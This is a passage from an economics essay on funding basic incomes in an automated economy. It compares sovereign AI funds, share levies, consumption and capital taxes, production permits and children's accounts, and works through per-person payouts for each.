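In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare this to the politics of oil. A government funded by oil doesn't need to tax its people, so it has less reason to educate or listen to them, and many such governments do neither. AI could put every government in that position. Norway is a counterexample, but it was a rich democracy with strong institutions before it found oil. Alaska is closer to the AI case in one respect, because its government gets very little of its money from taxing residents' wages, but it still has free elections, federal courts and an economy that needs workers.

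The usual reply is that rich countries already support many people who don't work. In 2010, for example, the British government that stopped payments to babies also promised to raise the state pension every year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%. Neither babies nor most pensioners had labour to withhold, but pensioners could vote. They had also paid into the system for decades, and younger voters hoped to draw a pension later.

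This suggests that people can keep their payments without economic leverage as long as they have political leverage. People who had never worked could not say that they had earned their payments, but unlike pensioners, they would be a majority. Even a majority may not be enough, though. Nearly every voter in Alaska receives the state's dividend, and it still shrank because voters wanted other things from the same money. Full automation might ease that conflict by making governments much richer.

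The deeper fear is that votes would stop counting, and none of these cases tests that. Kuwait comes closer, because foreigners do most of the work there, oil funds the government, and most Kuwaitis with jobs work for the state. The ruling family has long given citizens free health care, subsidised housing and secure jobs without needing much from them in return, which supports Trammell and Ho's view that such transfers can continue.

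In May 2024 Kuwait's emir suspended parliament for up to four years. Since then the government has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had gained it by marriage. It has promised some of them that they can keep their pensions and other benefits, but they have no vote to hold it to that promise.

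## Who pays, and how much the schemes could deliver

Kuwait can afford its promises because it has about 1.5 million citizens and a state fund of around $1 trillion, or about $650,000 per citizen. Sanders expects his AI fund to hold $7 trillion, which is only about $20,600 for each of 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 5% a year, each person would get about $1,000 annually.

Larger payments need much larger funds.

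| Yearly payment to each American | Cost a year | Fund needed at a 5% payout | Share of US household wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $340 billion | $6.8 trillion | 4% |
| $5,000 | $1.7 trillion | $34 trillion | 20% |
| $12,000 | $4.1 trillion | $82 trillion | 48% |
| $15,000 | $5.1 trillion | $102 trillion | 60% |

The last column assumes household wealth of about $170 trillion, the total implied by the Federal Reserve's figures for the top 1%. The $5,000 row matches the worked example near the start, in which everyone received equal title to a fifth of all capital. At a more cautious payout rate, such as Norway's 3%, payments of $12,000 would require a larger fund of $136 trillion.

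*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) uses a basic income of $15,000 as its example because that is slightly below the poverty line for a single person. Providing it would cost nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

Baby bonds look cheap by comparison, because only about 3.6 million Americans are born each year. Depositing $1,000 for each baby would cost $3.6 billion a year. Depositing $50,000 would cost $180 billion, or $45 billion if only the poorest quarter of babies got it.

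These figures describe today's economy. If automation multiplied output and asset prices by ten, a fund that paid everyone $12,000 would need less than 5% of household wealth. People might then think $12,000 was very little, but it would still pay for food.

### Buying shares, with or without debt

The least controversial way to build a fund is to buy shares at the market price. Sellers get full value, so the purchase itself redistributes nothing, and who bears the cost depends on which taxes pay for it. Building a fund this way is slow. If the government invested $1 trillion a year, nearly a fifth of current federal revenue, and the fund reinvested returns of 5%, the fund would take about 33 years to reach $82 trillion.

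Borrowing the money is faster, but the government has to pay interest. If shares return 7% and the debt costs 4%, giving everyone $1,000 a year would take $11 trillion of debt, raising federal debt from about 101% of annual output to about 136%. Giving everyone $12,000 a year would take $136 trillion, more than four times annual output, and borrowing on that scale would surely push up interest rates.

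Dynan and colleagues call a debt-financed fund a leveraged bet, like one the Japanese government has made for decades. They warn that if budget forecasts counted expected share returns without adjusting for risk, politicians might spend in anticipation of gains that never came.

### Levies paid in shares

A government can also require companies to hand over shares. Sanders would take half of each AI company at once. Varoufakis (2024), a former Greek finance minister, wants large technology companies to issue new shares to a public trust, which would pay everyone a dividend. He prefers this to a robot tax, which he considers unwieldy.

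Smaller levies add up if they recur. Under the plan for voters that Gardels reports, companies would give up shares worth 2% of their value every year. After 20 years, the original owners would have about two thirds of each company and the public one third. If shares return 5% a year, the levy takes 40% of that return, so it is in effect a heavy tax on capital.

Most of the cost of these levies falls on rich shareholders, but people with retirement accounts pay too. Suppose a woman has $10,000 in an index fund, with a third of it in companies that lose half their shares to the levy. She loses about $1,700. A yearly payment of $1,000 would make up for that within two years, but only if Congress released the money.

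A tax on profits could raise as much as a share levy, but Dynan and colleagues see three possible advantages in shares:

- Congress can lower a tax rate with a narrow majority, but giving up a public stake would face larger political and legal obstacles.
- People may regard dividends as income they have earned, not as redistribution.
- Companies avoid tax in order to pay their shareholders more, so a public shareholder would get part of whatever they saved.

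The third is the most convincing. Alaska's experience weakens the first, because keeping the fund did not protect the dividend.

A levy only on AI companies also requires a legal definition of an AI company. A bank that trains its own models might count as one, but it might avoid the levy by buying the same service from a supplier. Mark Garman, a retired Berkeley professor whose proposals Dynan and colleagues cite, would avoid this problem by applying the levy to all firms.

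### Why consumption taxes come first

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, ask what governments should tax as wages shrink. The most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, is

s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

Here s is the labour share of income, and ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, 18% when the share is 20%, and 5% when it is 5%.

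The two economists divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. A consumption tax then applies to anyone who spends money, whether it came from wages, dividends or an inheritance.

A consumption tax also discourages saving less than a tax on investment income does. If consumption is taxed at 25%, a woman with $1,000 can buy goods worth $800 today. If she invests the money for a year at 5%, she has $1,050 and can buy goods worth $840, so waiting still gets her 5% more. A 50% tax on her investment income instead would leave her with $1,025, halving her reward for waiting. The consumption tax has the same effect as taking 20% of everyone's wages and 20% of the wealth they already have.

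The rates could be high. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax would have to be about 37.5% to replace all current US taxes. Consumption is about two thirds of income, so paying everyone $12,000 would add 19 percentage points. At such rates, more people would buy things off the books, or cook at home when they would rather eat out. Growiec and colleagues add that consumption taxes generally take a larger share of income from the poor, though an equal payment to everyone would more than compensate most of them.

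Korinek and Lockwood would therefore also tax rents, meaning returns above what it takes to get someone to invest. Land is the standard example, because taxing it doesn't reduce the amount of it. Other examples are radio spectrum, orbital slots and monopoly profits. But natural resources account for less than 5% of income, according to Trammell and Patel. In today's economy, a 100% tax on the returns from natural resources would provide at most about $4,700 a person. To tax land, officials would also have to separate the value of each plot from that of the buildings on it.

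The same reasoning applies to taxes on AI. A tax on AI services that households buy, such as chatbot subscriptions or robot cleaning, is a consumption tax. A tax on every robot or AI chip makes firms invest less, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly postpone it. Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax (a tax on the text that AI models produce) to lose its effect over time because software's share of income eventually falls.

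Technology leaders tend to prefer taxing capital directly. OpenAI's policy paper proposes shifting taxes from payrolls towards corporate income and capital gains, Fortune (2026) reports. The investor Vinod Khosla would tax capital gains like wages and exempt people who earn under $100,000 from federal income tax. The exemption would help low-paid workers but not people with no income. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, according to WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions*.

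Direct taxes on capital become essential in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage. By then, AI systems, or a few owners who already have everything they want, would reinvest most of the economy's output, and a consumption tax would not reach that output. Taxing more capital now leaves less to grow and be taxed later. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax takes about 4% of AI capital each year, equal to a common estimate of the annual rate at which people discount the future. With faster growth and a different assumption about how people value consumption over time, the best rate is about 11%.

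### A surprise levy, and the fear of another

In theory, a one-off levy on existing capital would be a very efficient way to raise money, because it can't discourage investment that has already been made, such as a data centre that is already running. But there will be new data centres next year, and the government will have the same reason to take a share of them.

If investors expect a 10% chance each year of losing half of what they own to a levy, their average loss is 5% a year, enough to wipe out a 5% return. Korinek and Lockwood set the levy aside for this reason, and because people may see it as expropriation. They point out that an unexpected rise in consumption tax is partly such a levy, since it reduces what existing savings can buy.

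Sanders's bill would levy new capital as well as existing capital. Because the fund gets matching shares whenever a company issues more, a company that sold $100 million of new shares would have to give the fund another $100 million of them. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead, or to invest less.

### Public shares as insurance

Korinek and Lockwood think governments should consider public stakes before the first stage arrives, because nobody knows how far AI will advance. A tax rate that seems right today could be far too low if wages collapse. A public stake adjusts by itself, because its value should rise if AI replaces workers. If AI falls short of expectations, the stake earns little, but most people still have jobs.

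The government has to buy this insurance before the outcome is known. Dynan and colleagues suggest starting with modest purchases, or passing a law that triggers purchases once the capital share rises above a set level. They also note that waiting for proof might rule out some policies, because the people who gained from AI would have become more powerful. A trigger has a similar problem, because share prices would probably have risen by the time purchases began, and the public would pay much more for the same stake.

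### Paying people to work

Korinek and Lockwood would spend the revenue on a basic income. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025), an economist at Harvard Business School, doubts that a large basic income would be enough to help societies adjust to life without jobs. He notes that a basic income is the only form of redistribution in their model. He would consider large negative tax rates, so that someone who earned $5 an hour might get another $15 from the state. These subsidies could support new kinds of work, as well as work that people find meaningful but that pays badly today.

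Such a subsidy would be easy to abuse. Two neighbours could pay each other $5 an hour to mow each other's lawns, and both collect the $15. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research that supports tying payments to work only if work has benefits people overlook, such as friendships or political stability. Otherwise, people are better off getting the money and deciding for themselves whether to work.

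Weinzierl is also less worried about taxing capital. He argues that taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, which could outweigh some lost investment. That seems especially plausible if a few AI owners become enormously rich.

### Permits to build machines

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen and co-authors, companies would pay before they build anything. Under this "Plan A", the United States, China and other countries agree to keep AI-run industry in special zones and cap total production of robots and compute. Governments auction production permits, which companies can trade, and the auction revenue pays for a "Citizen's Dividend".

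The cap makes permits valuable. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 to build and earns $100,000 over its life. If companies want more permits than there are, they will bid up to $80,000 for one. Without a cap, companies would keep building robots until the extra profit disappeared, and nobody would pay for a permit. The public's dividend therefore depends on having fewer robots than it could have. In Plan A that is acceptable because the main purpose of the cap is to keep AI development slow enough to control.

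Growiec and colleagues consider the scheme equivalent to a tax on robots and compute combined with a basic income. They think it would be harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax because companies pay before they build, and they build in zones that governments monitor closely. The scheme would leave ownership concentrated.

Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports that the scenario's dividend reaches $1 million per person by 2035. For 340 million people that is $340 trillion, more than ten times current US output. The figure comes mainly from the scenario's assumption that growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33. Rodriguez and Cox report that Larsen and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

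### Anthropic's pledge

Companies can also give shares away voluntarily. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to its new Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add 2% for every 50% the company's value rises above a set baseline.

The fund might make large donations to non-profits or pay "specific populations" directly, and the company gives workers who lose out to AI as an example. It chose a wholly owned limited liability company instead of a charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. It rules out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

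Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May (Anthropic, 2026), so 5% of the company would be worth about $48 billion, or $142 for every American. If 5% of that were paid out each year, each person would get $7. Brady gives a value of $2 trillion for the company's stock market launch, which would raise each person's share to $294 and the yearly payment to $15.

The top-ups could matter more. Suppose the baseline is the May valuation, each step requires a further 50% rise from the last, and the board makes every top-up. If the company then became ten times as valuable, the fund would own 15% of it, worth about $4,260 per American or $213 a year. Americans would get a real share of the company's gains, but replacing wages would take dozens of gifts that size. Brady suggests that the company may also want public support before it sells shares to investors.

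### Stakes held by the federal government

The White House has been interested in public stakes since February 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund. That August the government took a 10% stake in Intel, paid for with $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded the company. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, linked the deal to the idea of such a fund and said he expected more like it. The administration has since taken stakes in several mining companies.

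The US government has taken stakes in large companies before, including the insurer AIG, General Motors and Citigroup during the 2008 financial crisis, but it sold those stakes within a few years. It made about $23 billion on AIG and lost about $11 billion on General Motors.

The current stakes would also be small per person. The government's stake in Intel had grown to about $45 billion by July, or $131 per American. Adding the 5% that OpenAI has discussed giving and Anthropic's initial 5% would bring the total to about $400 a person, which would pay $20 a year. No law gives citizens a claim on the Intel shares, and the government could sell them to cover ordinary spending.

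### Capital that moves away

A country that taxes capital heavily gives companies a reason to build elsewhere. An existing data centre can't leave, but its owner can build the next one in another country. Dynan and colleagues expect a higher tax to raise less money and damage growth more if countries don't coordinate.

Growiec and colleagues report that Garman suggests basing companies' contributions on their domestic sales. A company that made 30% of its sales in the United States might owe the levy on 30% of its value, wherever it had its headquarters. It could avoid paying only by giving up American customers. Taxes on land and consumption are also hard to avoid, because land can't move and shoppers are unlikely to.

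### Less private saving

Public grants may also lead people to save less. If a family that planned to save $20,000 for a child stops because the state deposits $50,000, total saving rises by only $30,000. Total saving could fall if the government took the $50,000 from rich people who would have invested nearly all of it. In an automated economy, less investment means fewer machines and lower output.

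Britain's Child Trust Fund is weak evidence that public grants lead parents to save less. The scheme had no detectable effect on total savings. Parents may have cut their own saving in response, but a survey could also miss a sum as small as £250. Any such cut should be smallest among the poorest families, who have almost no savings to reduce.

### Countries without AI companies

Most countries have no large AI company to impose a levy on. If foreigners own the machines that replace a country's workers, much of the income goes abroad. Growiec and colleagues point out that this could make the country more equal, but only by making it poorer. Its government could still tax what residents spend on AI services, or buy shares in foreign companies as Norway does, but a poor country has little money to invest.

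Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust argues for a global dividend in *The Missing Institution*. If Sanders's $7 trillion fund were shared among the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, each would own $854 and receive $43 a year, about a sixth of GiveDirectly's basic income in Kenya. Matching the Kenyan payment worldwide would take a fund of about $45 trillion. Most of the money would have to come from American shareholders, who don't share an electorate with the recipients in Kenya.

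### The wait for children's accounts

A large enough deposit at birth could eventually replace a basic income. To receive $12,000 a year at a 5% payout, an 18-year-old needs $240,000. A deposit of about $100,000 at birth would grow to that amount by age 18 if it earned 5% a year after inflation. Giving every baby in the country that deposit would cost $360 billion a year, about the same as paying each American $1,000 a year.

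But if the deposits began in 2027, nobody would receive anything until 2045. By 2060 the accounts would cover people aged 18 to 33, about a fifth of adults. Someone who is 30 today would never get one. If wages disappeared in the 2030s, the government would have to support every adult from other money while the accounts grew. At $12,000 each, that would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, nine times as much as the deposits.
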